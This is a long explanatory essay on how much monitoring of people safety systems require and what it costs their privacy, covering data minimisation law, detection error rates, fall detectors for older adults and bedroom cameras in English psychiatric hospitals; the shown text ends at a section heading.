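# How Much Monitoring of People Safety Requires, and What It Costs Their Privacy

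## What safety monitoring needs to know about people

Safety monitoring means checking a running system for signs that someone is about to be harmed. Much of it works by watching people. For example, a factory robot arm that must stop when someone comes near needs a signal that a body is within the distance the arm travels before it halts. The signal does not need to identify the person. Either a camera or a light curtain (a row of beams that a body interrupts) can stop the arm, but a camera also picks up a person's face, way of walking and hours at the bench, while a light curtain picks up hardly any of this.

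Other systems leave less room for that choice. Every correct alarm from a bedside monitor for epileptic seizures reveals medical information to whoever responds. To show that the arm stops in time, the robot's maker has to record people walking towards it and have someone review the recordings. The amount of monitoring that safety requires depends on the danger and on what people want the record for.

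Safety assurance is evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system keeps the risk of harm acceptably low. Part of that evidence comes from monitors, which are people, programs or organisations that receive data about a system or its users and judge whether something is unsafe. They often check the data against a specification, a precise statement of what must always or never happen, such as "the arm never moves while a person is inside the marked zone". *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) describes an apparent conflict with privacy, because checking a specification seems to require access to the trace of what the system did, and that trace may contain exactly what someone wants to protect.

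The useful definition of privacy for judging monitoring is how much control people have over what others learn about them and what others do with that information. A warehouse worker may not mind a forklift's sensor detecting her, but she may object strongly if a manager brings up the same sensor log in a conversation about her breaks.

### Four uses of a record

Once the arm has stopped, the operator could delete the signal that stopped it. But operators often have reasons to keep it, because stopping the machine is only one of four uses for a record of people near it.

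Immediate intervention requires the least data. The monitor processes only the last second or so of data and can then overwrite it. Identity matters only when the response depends on it. For example, a nurse has to know which room to run to, and perhaps that the patient there takes blood thinners.

Measuring a monitor's accuracy before it is put into use takes more information about people than running it does. Testers need ground truth, the best available record of what really happened, from a source other than the monitor under test. This record is usually more detailed than anything the monitor uses. For example, to find out whether a pressure mat registers every person who steps on it, testers film the mat. They also have to review the periods when the monitor raised no alarm, because that is where the missed events are. One design meant to protect privacy saves only a short clip around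 each alarm, so developers can review the false alarms but not the misses.

Accident investigators do not know in advance what they will want to ask. They might ask whether the guard was open, how long the operator had been on shift, or whether the arm had behaved oddly the week before. They may want names so that they can talk to people, and they want a record that nobody with a stake in the outcome could have edited.

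To improve the system, engineers want labelled examples from many different people, especially cases the monitor got wrong. Names are of little use to them, but they can only check whether the monitor works as well for wheelchair users as for people on foot if the data show who uses a wheelchair. In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, a report on British police and intelligence work, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) name the collection of training data and the uncertainty of the software's output as the two main sources of added privacy concern when agencies adopt AI.

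So the claim that "safety needs the video" can't be tested until the speaker says which use the video is for. An investigator's need for a month of footage isn't evidence that the stop function needs it. Investigators may also still need video even if the stop function works with a light curtain.

### Where designers can protect privacy

Designers can protect privacy at six points between the sensor and the person who uses the data: what the device senses, where the data are processed, what leaves the device, how long the data are kept, who may see them, and what they may be used for.

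The choice of what to sense is the hardest to undo. Hackers can't steal information that a light curtain never captured, and managers can't obtain it, but investigators can't obtain it either.

With on-device processing, the device that captures sensor data also analyses them, and only the result leaves it. Pictures may exist for a fraction of a second before the device reduces them to "zone occupied" or "zone clear". However, an outside body then has to trust the result. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a system that checks itself lacks credibility where independent validation matters, just as the public would have little confidence in hospitals that certified themselves. Cryptographers have partial solutions, including encrypted computation, which can let an outside monitor learn only whether a system met its specification, and differential privacy, which adds measured noise to published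 statistics.

If images must leave the device, obfuscation can hide identity or detail while keeping what the task needs, for instance by blurring faces or sending stick figures. But less detail does not always mean less exposure. Janjeva and colleagues describe a long argument over communications data, which records who contacted whom and when, but not the content. Some consider collecting it less intrusive than reading messages. Others reply that it is just as intrusive because of what an analyst can infer from it in combination with other techniques. A year's log of when a bathroom sensor fired would raise the same problem at home.

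Short retention limits how much a leak or a curious colleague can reveal, but it also leaves investigators with less data. Access raises the question of whether inspection by a machine counts as an intrusion at all. Janjeva and colleagues discuss a 2020 case about live facial recognition by South Wales Police. On their reading, the court considered the software's processing of an unmatched face passive, and found a material intrusion only when the system flags someone and an officer reviews the match. Critics answer that such a system puts a whole crowd under surveillance, and that intrusions too small to matter for each person can add up. The dispute is unresolved, and it affects any design that protects privacy mainly by ensuring that no human looks at the data.

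Function creep happens when an organisation collects data for safety and then uses them for another purpose, such as discipline or marketing. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) prohibits this through the principle of purpose limitation, which requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, gives marketing and employee monitoring as examples of such misuse in *Video devices & data protection* (2026), its summary for users of security cameras. Because the organisation already holds the data, such a rule protects people only while the organisation follows it.

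### What a reduced record loses

Each of these protections except the last two replaces a full record with a smaller one. Write X for the full record, T for the reduced record that a designer makes from it, and Z for the dangerous state. The reduction costs the monitor nothing if

P(Z given X) = P(Z given T)

for every record that can occur. Someone who holds only T then judges danger exactly as likely as they would with X in front of them.

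Suppose a camera system watches a swimming pool for drowning and records each submerged swimmer's face, position and time under water. Removing the face from this data probably wouldn't change the estimated probability that a swimmer is in trouble, but it could if the lifeguards know which children cannot swim, because identity would then carry information about danger. Removing the time under water would change the estimate a great deal.

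When the two probabilities differ, the loss is the rise in missed events at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless moments that set off an alarm. The rate must stay fixed because any monitor can catch more emergencies by alarming more often. Let M(X, α) be the smallest share of dangerous events that any detector can miss when it works from X with a false-alarm rate of α. The loss is then M(T, α) − M(X, α).

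Suppose swimmers in the pool go under 1,000 times, 20 of them in trouble and 980 just diving. Of the 20 in trouble, 18 stay under for more than half a minute, and so do 49 of the 980 divers. Nothing else in the record distinguishes the two groups. A detector that alarms after half a minute has a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches 18 of the 20 emergencies. Without the time under water, all submersions look alike, so the best anyone can do at the same false-alarm rate is to alarm at random on 5% of them, which on average catches one emergency and misses 19. Removing the time under water therefore lowers the share of emergencies caught by 85 percentage points, from 90% to 5%, while blurring the faces instead would not lower it at all.

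No detector that works from T can beat the best one that works from X. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) notes in passing that anyone who holds the full record X can degrade it to T and then use only T. Every combination of misses and false alarms that is possible with T is therefore also possible with X.

Real detectors are not ideal, and processing their input can make them more accurate. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that such processing never helps an ideal classifier, and then study one that has to learn from examples. Their data fall into two classes, each scattered around its own centre in a space of many dimensions. The classifier estimates the two centres from a limited number of examples and assigns each new point to the nearer one. Every superfluous dimension adds error to those estimates. They then project the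 data onto fewer dimensions while keeping the full distance between the centres. They prove that, with equal numbers of examples per class, this lowers the classification error (in a close approximation) for a training set of any finite size.

Their formula shows how big the effect can be. With ten examples of each class, 1,000 dimensions and centres four standard deviations apart, the classifier errs about 30% of the time. After projection onto 100 dimensions, it errs about 10% of the time, compared with about 2% for an ideal classifier. The gain depends on preserving the direction in which the classes differ, and a filter chosen to hide faces may not preserve it. If a team's detector works better on silhouettes than on video, the team probably trained the video detector on too few examples, and with more it might outperform the silhouette detector.

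Richer data can also do harm when the response to it follows a fixed rule. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) considers data that someone else acts on, using a rule the people collecting the data cannot change. It divides the expected loss into the loss that would remain even with the best use of the data and the extra loss from the actual rule falling short of that use. Richer data never increases the first part, but it can increase the second by more than it reduces the first.

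For example, a hypothetical guard responds to a warning only when it is more likely than not to be real, although a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a wasted trip. With a coarse record, each of 200 warnings has a 60% chance of being real, so the guard responds to all of them and wastes 80 trips. A richer record splits the same warnings into 100 with a 45% chance and 100 with a 75% chance. The guard now ignores the first group, missing 45 emergencies, and wastes 25 trips on the second. The total harm is equivalent to 45 × 9 + 25 = 430 wasted trips. Withholding the richer record would bring this back down to 80, but so would telling the guard to respond to any warning with more than a 10% chance of being real. Evidence that people do worse with more data may therefore be a reason to change their decision rule before changing the data.

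The test P(Z given X) = P(Z given T) concerns one dangerous state, but investigators may ask about others. *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (De Heide, 2026) considers reducing data before knowing what later users will have to decide. For finite sets of records and possible states of the world, T serves every later decision as well as X only if T is sufficient, meaning that once T is known, the rest of X gives no further information about which state is the true one. If no two distinct records support the possible states in the same proportions, only a relabelled copy of the full record is sufficient. Preparing for unknown questions can also require collecting more data. If somebody will ask one of *m* unrelated yes-or-no questions after collection has stopped, and no observation bears on more than one of them, being ready for all of them takes on average exactly *m* times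 as many observations as being ready for one.

De Heide stresses that these are extreme cases. Coarser records can be enough when the list of later decisions is limited or a small loss is acceptable. A company that writes down what it will and will not investigate shortens that list and can discard more.

An average error rate can hide which people bear the errors. Van Rooyen compares two signals that lead to the same average error. One is equally noisy for two groups of people, and the other is perfect for one group but twice as noisy for the other. If the decision-maker must have equal error rates in both groups (equalised odds), the uneven signal becomes worthless, because the only rules that meet this requirement ignore the signal. A blur that leaves standing people easy to detect but makes wheelchair users hard to tell from furniture would be uneven in this way, and a single figure for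 missed events would not reveal it.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Sensitivity is the share of real dangerous events that a monitor detects. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to a real dangerous event. The two can differ greatly when dangerous events are rare.

Suppose a much busier pool records 100,000 submersions, of which 10 are emergencies. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of only 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 emergencies. It also raises about 1,000 alarms over people who are fine. Of roughly 1,009 alarms, 9 are real, a positive predictive value of 0.9%. In general, with sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and a share p of moments that are dangerous,

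positive predictive value = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about one in 11,000. The share of real alarms also rises where the danger is more common. In a beginners' pool where one submersion in 100 is an emergency, the same detector has a positive predictive value of about 48%, so the value for one place is a poor guide to the value for another.

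False alarms matter for privacy because each one gives somebody a reason to look at a person who was in no danger. They also create demand for more data, since a lifeguard facing 1,009 alarms will reasonably want a picture with each one. According to research that Janjeva and colleagues cite, intelligence analysts generally regard missed events as the most serious error and tolerate more false alarms when time is short or the stakes are high. Whoever sets a threshold on that basis also decides how many uninvolved people will be examined.

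Rarity also makes sensitivity hard to measure, so a monitor that needs almost no data to act may need a great deal of test data before anyone has grounds to rely on it. If a detector catches nine out of ten emergencies, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, at the customary 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that it misses no more than one emergency in 100, a tester needs about 300 emergencies without a single miss. At 10 emergencies per 100,000 submersions, the tester would have to record about three million submersions, or stage emergencies and hope they resemble real ones.

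### Data minimisation, necessity and proportionality

European data protection law requires data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. Under the GDPR, the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary (Irish Data Protection Commission, *Principles of Data Protection*). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read minimisation together with necessity in *TK v Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (2019), a case under the GDPR's predecessor about three cameras in a Romanian block of flats. Burglars had struck the building and vandals had repeatedly damaged its lift, despite an intercom and card-entry system. The owners' association could film without a resident's consent only if less restrictive means could not reasonably achieve the same security as effectively. The judges expected it to consider,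 for example, whether the cameras could run only at night and whether to obscure images of areas that needed no surveillance. They left the Romanian court to decide whether the actual cameras met this test.

A reduced record that works slightly worse is harder to judge, because its benefit has to be weighed against its interference with people's rights, a test known as proportionality. In its *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises EU lawmakers to establish first that a measure is effective and the least intrusive option, then weigh it, and look for safeguards if the interference is too great. In the Romanian case, the CJEU wanted that weighing to include how sensitive the data are, how many people have access to them and by what means. These tests do not set how many missed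 emergencies would be acceptable in return for hiding people's faces. Practitioners also use "necessity" inconsistently. Janjeva and colleagues found in British interviews that it sometimes meant a pressing social need and sometimes the lack of a less intrusive alternative. The tests apply only to personal data, and what counts as personal is under negotiation. The European Commission proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. Member states rejected this change in the position they agreed in October 2026, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position at that point.

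## Fall detectors in the homes of older people

A fall detector calls for help when someone has fallen and may be unable to call for it. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of people aged 65 and over who live in the community fall at least once a year. Some cannot get up. Hours on the floor raise the risk of hypothermia, dehydration, pneumonia and death, and someone who lives alone may lie there until a visitor comes. To send help, the detector only has to establish that a person is on the floor at a certain address, but to do this it has to keep sensing day and night in rooms where people sleep, dress and wash.

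### How each sensor detects a fall

Most wearable detectors use an accelerometer in a watch, pendant or phone. It measures acceleration along three axes, and software combines the readings into one magnitude, √(x² + y² + z²). While the wearer stands still, this equals the pull of gravity. The magnitude drops during a fall, spikes on impact and then settles, with the body at a new angle. Simple detectors raise an alarm when the spike passes a threshold, and others learn to recognize falls from examples. Jumping or sitting down hard can produce similar readings.

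The same readings can reveal much more. *Privacy-Enhancing Fall Detection from Remote Sensor Data Using Multi-Party Computation* (Mainali and Shepherd, 2019) cites work in which software recognised wearers by their gait, detected whether they were walking, sitting or asleep, and estimated their position by adding up their movements from a known starting point. The paper's own system splits the readings among several servers without revealing them to any of the servers. A wearable also goes wherever its wearer goes, including the toilet and the street, but the wearer can take it off.

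Once an ordinary camera is on the wall, the resident doesn't have to do anything for it to work. A simple program separates the moving person from the background and draws a rectangle around them, which is tall and narrow for someone standing and usually low and wide for someone on the floor. Newer programs estimate where the person's joints are and track them. The picture also shows faces, clothes, visitors, care staff and whatever anyone in the room is doing.

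In a depth camera, each pixel records a distance. Many models send out near-infrared light and measure what comes back, so they also work in the dark. Software can use the distances to fit a stick figure to the body and check whether it drops and stays down, without the camera needing to record a face. The body's outline still shows how someone walks, when they go to bed and whether a second person is there. It may also show how they dress. *Attitudes and perspectives of older adults on technologies for assessing frailty* (Bian, Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes focus groups in which one participant remarked that a depth camera might record someone not dressing properly, which a clinician could read as a further sign of decline.

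Thermal sensors detect people because people are warmer than the room. A fall appears as a warm patch that sinks and stops moving. How much else the sensor shows depends on its resolution. A cheap array may measure only an eight-by-eight grid of temperatures, which is enough to show that someone is in bed or that two people are in the room. A thermal camera with many more pixels produces an actual picture. In *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*, Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025) warn that viewers can identify people and activities in such a picture without further processing, and they consider the privacy concerns as significant as those of ordinary video.

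Radar sends out radio waves and analyses the echoes. In the common design for indoor use, the frequency sweeps upwards in short chirps. The further an echo has travelled, the more its frequency differs from that of the wave being sent when it returns, which gives the distance. Changes from one chirp to the next give the speed. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar*, feed such signals to two small neural networks on a circuit board about four centimetres long. One network checks the last five seconds for a fall followed by stillness, and the other checks only the last second for the drop itself. The device raises an alarm when both agree. Radar registers presence, position and movement without producing a picture, and one of the earlier systems that Oh and colleagues cite also tracks a person's breathing after a fall.

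### What remains without a picture

Lahr and colleagues consider radar's lack of a direct image an advantage, and they think identifying people from radar data would take substantial effort. That seems right if a stranger obtains an unlabelled recording. Radar does less to protect the identity of someone who lives alone, because the alarm company knows whose flat the sensor is in. This anonymity mainly helps visitors, care staff and people who share a room.

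Fall detectors that don't record faces may still make people identifiable. Software can recognise people by their gait from accelerometer readings, and depth cameras and radar record the same movements from across the room. The maker of a particular sensor would have to test whether it records them in enough detail to identify someone.

Monitoring data can also be medically sensitive when it shows no faces. Khanna and colleagues describe a study by Adeli and colleagues in a Canadian dementia unit, where a depth sensor recorded how 54 patients walked. The researchers used a model to predict from these recordings and other patient data who would fall in the next four weeks. It correctly identified 73% of the patients who fell and 73% of those who did not. The researchers used radio tags to tell whose gait they were recording, so the study does not show that the depth data alone identified anyone.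 But it does mean that a log of stick figures kept for a month can be used to forecast someone's health. Lahr and colleagues point out that a mattress sensor that detects when a patient gets up can also estimate their stages of sleep.

Deleting a fall detector's data quickly limits most of the other inferences that can be drawn from it. Detecting a fall requires only seconds of data, while finding a trend in someone's gait or counting their toilet visits requires weeks of records. A depth camera that stores nothing may therefore reveal less than a motion sensor whose log a relative can read.

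### Staged falls and real ones

*Fall Detection in Elderly People* (Gorce and Jacquier-Bret, 2025), the largest recent comparison of sensors, reviewed 80 studies of detectors for homes. Wearables had the lowest average sensitivity, or share of falls detected, at 87.5%, compared with 89.2% for sensors placed in the room and 97.6% for combinations of a wearable and a camera, though only seven studies tried such combinations. On average, 83.3% of alarms from wearables were real, compared with 91.8% of alarms from sensors in the room.

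These differences are a weak basis for choosing a sensor. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret pooled every figure the studies reported, 363 for sensitivity alone, so a study that tried ten algorithms counted ten times. By their measure of effect size, the type of sensor accounts for about 2% of the variation in sensitivity. They also did not separate cameras from depth sensors or radar, the comparison that matters most for privacy. Nearly half of the studies that reported sensitivity had at least one result of 100%, which is a reason to be suspicious of the figures.

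The main reason for such scores is that the falls were simulated. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret note this, and add that many researchers trained and tested their algorithms on parts of the same dataset, recorded under similar conditions. In dementia research, Khanna and colleagues found that six of 13 studies relied on healthy people acting out falls or other movements. Several detectors tested on staged falls scored between 95% and 100%. Volunteers who drop onto a mat know that the fall is coming and have normal reflexes, whereas dementia disturbs people's coordination and slows the reflexes that protect them as they fall.

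A good result on staged falls can establish little, as a radar detector tested by Oh and colleagues shows. On 14 one-minute recordings not used for training, it detected 13 of 14 falls and raised no false alarms. All the data came from three people, none of them elderly. With so few falls, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 68.5% to 98.7%. The absence of false alarms is even weaker evidence, because the recordings lasted only 14 minutes in total. Oh and colleagues calculate that it rules out only rates above about 14 an hour, or more than 300 a day. A detector that averaged one false alarm an hour would have had a 79% chance of raising none in the same test.

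In this test, the network that looked for the drop detected all 14 falls on its own, with no false alarms. When both networks had to agree, the system missed one fall. Requiring agreement helped in a second test on other movements, where the drop network classified some running and jumping as falls. Oh and colleagues also count a fall only if the person stays down, so the system is designed not to raise an alarm if someone gets up with a broken wrist. This is a defensible choice for summoning an ambulance, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of a study that counts every fall. Two of the authors work for Infineon, which makes the evaluation board.

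Fall detectors can perform much worse in use than in laboratories. Lahr and colleagues report that radar detected falls reliably in laboratories, with few false alarms, but that more than half of the alarms from radar systems in nursing homes have been false.

### Real falls in a Japanese care home

In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) mounted depth cameras on the ceilings of residents' rooms in a care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. The cameras ran day and night for 22 to 63 days per resident, producing distance measurements and greyscale infrared images. Software inside each camera located 18 points on the body, tracked the resulting skeleton and sent an alert when its movement matched a fall.

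The recordings covered 6,272 hours and contained 74 falls. The system detected 39 of them, a sensitivity of 52.7%. Staff, who relied on seeing a fall, hearing a loud noise or being told of a fall, recorded 21, or 28.4%. After the first four residents, the developers updated the software to correct faults. For the remaining three residents, the updated system detected 23 of 34 falls, or 67.6%, while staff recorded 29.4%.

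The system's alarms were real 45.3% of the time. That implies about 47 false alarms out of 86 in the equivalent of 261 days, or 0.18 per room per day. One every five or six days might be tolerable in a single room, but a home with 50 such rooms would have about nine a day.

The update looks less impressive when false alarms are counted. Working back from the published percentages, the system detected 40% of falls before the update, with about 0.12 false alarms a day, and 67.6% afterwards, with about 0.22 a day. Some of the gain may come from raising alarms more readily, and the residents monitored before and after the update were different people, so Kamo and colleagues do not credit the update with the whole improvement.

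These residents also fell very often, about once every three and a half days on average. If the same system, with its later performance, monitored someone who falls once a year, it would raise about 80 false alarms a year and have a two-in-three chance of detecting the fall. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The false-alarm rate might well be lower for someone without a movement disorder, but it would have to be far lower for most alarms to be real.

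Only seven residents took part, and six of them had all 74 falls. Because each person tends to fall in their own way, this is much weaker evidence about other residents than 74 falls by 74 people would be. Sunwels, the company that runs the care home, is listed among the authors' affiliations, and one of the two people who reviewed the footage seems to work for it. Neither reviewer knew what the system or the staff had reported, which limits the potential for bias. The software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun it.

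To obtain the ground truth, the two reviewers had to watch all the recordings from the residents' rooms. No less intrusive source would have been accurate enough. Staff reports missed more than two thirds of the falls, and Khanna and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which incident reports agreed with video about the cause of a fall only 45.5% of the time. Even in the radar experiment, Oh and colleagues needed video footage to mark when each fall began. A system that sends only alerts can therefore still depend on researchers first watching a few consenting residents in their bedrooms, although later users do not have to be watched.

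Reviewers could also see from the recordings how residents fell, which an alert could not show. Almost 30% of the falls happened while the resident was reaching for something, and most were backwards. Kamo and colleagues suggest that self-locking wheelchairs and footrests that stay up by default might prevent some of these falls.

### Would an ordinary camera have done better?

The system missed 35 of the 74 falls, a sensitivity of 52.7%, but the study doesn't support attributing these misses to privacy protection. Reviewers found all 74 falls in the greyscale footage, including every fall that staff had reported within the camera's view, so the images contained enough to recognise the falls that the system missed. The misses occurred when software reduced the images to a skeleton and applied a rule to it. The developers tried to correct faults of this kind, such as joints in the wrong place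 and trouble separating the resident from the background.

An ordinary colour camera might have helped the software by day, since colour helps to distinguish a person from a blanket. At night it would have needed the lights on, and 12 of the 74 falls happened between 10 pm and 5 am. A German prototype that combined an all-round colour camera with infrared and a microphone gives some support to these doubts about ordinary cameras. According to Khanna and colleagues, it detected 85% of 553 falls, but three healthy people had staged them.

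The way to settle the matter is to run detectors on full and reduced versions of the same footage. Edgcomb and Vahid did this in *Automated fall detection on privacy-enhanced video* (2012), with 23 short scenes in which one actor fell or went about normal activities. They hid the actor behind a blur, a silhouette, an oval or a box, and ran the same detector on each version. The rates published by UC Riverside, where they worked, fit 11 scenes with falls and 12 without:

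| Version of the video | Falls detected, of 11 | False alarms, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10 | 1 |
| Blur | 11 | 4 |
| Silhouette | 10 | 3 |
| Oval | 10 | 1 |
| Box | 9 | 1 |

The oval matched the raw video exactly. The other differences are only one to three scenes, too few to rank the methods. With the blur, the detector caught every fall but raised four times as many false alarms, because the blurred figure blended into the background.

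Another reason not to read much into the tie is that the detector used only the height and width of a rectangle around whatever was moving, and these are nearly the same whether or not the person inside is visible. Raw video had little chance of doing better, because the program discarded the extra detail it contained. In another experiment, the Riverside researchers made the scenes harder by having an actor move chairs or throw his hands in the air. The rectangle detector then correctly dismissed only 43% of the harmless scenes. When the researchers manually marked the position of the head and gave the detector that instead, it dismissed 71% and still caught the same share of falls. A silhouette or stick figure shows where the head is, but a box over the whole body hides it, so designers who know that the head matters can choose a format that shows it. Software can also learn what to hide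 and what to keep.

Obscuring people in video makes monitoring less accurate, but adapted algorithms can recover some of the loss. Edgcomb (2014), in *Automated Video-Based Fall Detection*, acknowledges that silhouettes, ovals and boxes degrade monitoring somewhat compared with raw video. In one set of Riverside tests, obscuring the person lowered average sensitivity from 100% to 86%, and algorithms adapted to the obscured images raised it to 92%. The share of harmless scenes correctly dismissed fell from 100% to 79%, then rose to 90% with the adapted algorithms.

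People may also have to check an alarm by eye. For *Privacy perception and fall detection accuracy for in-home video assistive monitoring* (2012), Edgcomb and Vahid asked 376 people to judge such videos, and the oval again gave the best balance between privacy and recognising falls.

All of these scenes were acted. Nobody seems to have published the same test on real falls by older people, with an ordinary camera and a depth camera or radar covering the same room. It is therefore unknown how much less accurate the more private sensor is, or whether it is less accurate at all with good software.

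### What older people accept

Tham, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults' Acceptance*, reviewed 50 studies of what people aged 60 and over think about cameras in their own homes. Privacy was the main objection. In several studies, people who would allow motion sensors or microphones refused cameras. Blurring the image or showing only silhouettes made cameras more acceptable, and many participants would accept a camera only on that condition. In focus groups, Bian and colleagues likewise found that 14 of 15 participants were uncomfortable with a standard camera at home and that all 15 were more positive about a depth camera. But these were volunteers in Toronto to whom the researchers showed devices for measuring frailty, and their approval in a meeting room doesn't mean they would live with one at home.

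Some objections have little to do with pictures. Participants in the studies that Tham and colleagues reviewed worried that relatives would use what the system revealed to move them into a care home. This would be function creep within the family, and showing only a silhouette would do little to prevent it. One woman disliked the idea of somebody knowing when she was napping. Many wanted to control when the system recorded and who received the data. Some wanted the data to go only to their children, while others wanted it to go to doctors but not to their children.

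People who felt they had no choice found ways to evade the cameras. In one study, participants covered the lenses, hid behind furniture and walked backwards so that the system couldn't detect their faces. A detector's sensitivity in the laboratory doesn't show how well it will detect falls when people evade it in these ways.

Acceptance also changes with circumstances. Most people wanted cameras kept out of bathrooms and bedrooms, but some who were afraid of falling there wanted them in those rooms. In another study, participants preferred sensors without cameras, but the preference reversed when the researchers asked them to imagine a dangerous situation such as a fall. Many said they would accept monitoring if the alternative was a care home, though they would be agreeing under pressure. People also put off using the technology. In one survey, 95.5% thought it would be useful later in life,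 but 25.3% thought it useful now and 15.5% were willing to use it now.

### When a less accurate sensor protects more people

A detector protects only those who let it in. As a first approximation, the share of falls that lead to an alarm is

protection = uptake × sensitivity.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people living alone, who between them have 1,000 falls a year that require help, 30% would accept an ordinary camera that detects 90% of falls, and 70% would accept a depth sensor that detects 65%. If falls are spread evenly across the group, the cameras would detect 270 falls and the depth sensors 455. The depth sensors would detect more falls than the cameras as long as more than about 42% of people accepted them.

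The share of falls that a wearable detects depends on how many people accept it, how sensitive it is, and how often they are wearing it when they fall. If 80% of people accept a pendant with a sensitivity of 90% but wear it during only half of their falls, it detects 360 of every 1,000 falls. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret note that older people often forget or resist wearing such devices, and the problem is worse for people with dementia.

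Offering people a choice would do better than installing the same device for everyone. If everyone who accepts a camera gets one, and the 40% who would accept only a depth sensor get that instead, the total rises to 530.

The formula assumes that people who accept a device fall as often as those who refuse it. They probably fall more often, since Tham and colleagues found greater acceptance among people who had already fallen. Suppose the 300 people who accept cameras have half of all the falls, and that they would accept depth sensors too. The cameras then detect 450 falls and the depth sensors 511, so the depth sensors' advantage shrinks from 185 falls to 61. If acceptance were somewhat more strongly linked to risk, the cameras would detect more falls than the depth sensors.

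The formula also omits false alarms. At the later rate in the Japanese study, 700 depth sensors would raise about 154 false alarms a day, compared with one or two real ones. Someone would have to phone, visit or look at a picture each time. Users in the studies reviewed by Tham and colleagues disliked false alarms and feared burdening their relatives with them, so a detector that raises many may also lose users over time.

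### Do the alarms reduce harm?

An alarm after a fall can shorten the time a person spends on the floor, but it can't prevent the fall. There is little direct evidence even for this benefit. Khanna and colleagues describe a three-month pilot in a Turkish nursing home, in which 13 residents had a radar device and 13 did not. The device detected the one fall in its group and staff came promptly, while staff discovered the two falls in the other group only afterwards. The pilot illustrates how the device should work, but three falls are too few to show how often it does.

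Some systems aim to prevent falls by warning staff when a frail patient starts to get up. The strongest result Khanna and colleagues report is a 48% drop in night-time falls after a British dementia unit installed a camera-based system. But the study of that unit was retrospective, so it is hard to rule out other changes there as the cause.

*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of how detection systems in hospitals and care homes affected falls and injuries. Only one, in an American dementia unit, found a significant reduction in falls, of 1.6 a month. None found a significant reduction in injuries. One study estimated 44% fewer injurious falls with the system, but its margin of error ran from an 83% reduction to a 79% increase. A British trial estimated 60% more injurious falls, but its margin of error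 also included no effect. Frequent false alarms led to alarm fatigue, in which staff respond less to any alarm.

Better detection may have hidden some of the benefit. Lee and colleagues note that studies attributed higher fall rates in monitored groups to more complete recording. By the Japanese figures, a care home that switched from counting staff reports to counting the system's confirmed alarms would have recorded nearly twice as many falls, even if residents fell no more often. Trials could avoid this problem by counting fractures or by measuring how long people lie on the floor, though Lee and colleagues did not set out to compare time on the floor. They conclude that the evidence so far does not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. They did not examine private homes, where no nurse is on site to answer the alarm.

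## Cameras in psychiatric hospital bedrooms

Staff in psychiatric hospitals have to watch for deliberate harm as well as accidents, and many of the people they watch are not free to leave. In England they do part of this watching with Oxevision, a camera system on the bedroom wall that measures a patient's pulse and breathing and alerts staff to possible danger. The *Brief guide* to such systems from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects English hospitals, dates their widespread use to 2018 or earlier. Half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these hospitals, have used Oxevision, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* (October 2026). Oxevision's maker, Oxehealth, renamed itself and the product LIO in August 2025, according to the *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings*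 from Stop Oxevision, a campaign by people with experience of psychiatric wards.

### What the camera records and what staff see

The device is a box, shaped so that nobody can tie a ligature to it, with an infrared-sensitive camera inside. The camera can measure a patient's pulse because skin reflects slightly less light each time the heart pushes blood into it, and can measure breathing from the movement of the chest. Oxevision's software also tracks where the patient is and alerts staff when, for example, the patient gets out of bed or spends unusually long in the bathroom. Staff see the alerts and readings on a screen in the nurses' station or on a tablet.

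Staff can watch the room for up to 15 seconds at a time when they measure vital signs or respond to an alert, and after an alert they see only blurred video, according to *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review by Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024). This implies that the video is clear while they take a pulse. In *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology*, Dewa, Broyd and colleagues (2023) describe a stricter rule at Broadmoor, a high-secure hospital, where staff could view unblurred video only with express permission in exceptional circumstances. The difference matters to patients because staff who check their pulse on clear video may see them undressed.

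The 15-second limit applies only to what staff see. The camera has to keep running between checks to raise alerts. Dewa and colleagues report that the system stores encrypted video for up to 24 hours and then overwrites it. Staff can also look up a patient's pulse and breathing over the past 24 hours and read reports on their activity, according to the *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy* of RDaSH, a trust in the north of England.

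The stored video is mainly useful to people investigating an incident. After a patient at Broadmoor died in his room, one nurse told Dewa and colleagues that Oxevision had helped narrow down the time of death and rule out some assumptions about what had gone wrong.

### The checks it supplements or replaces

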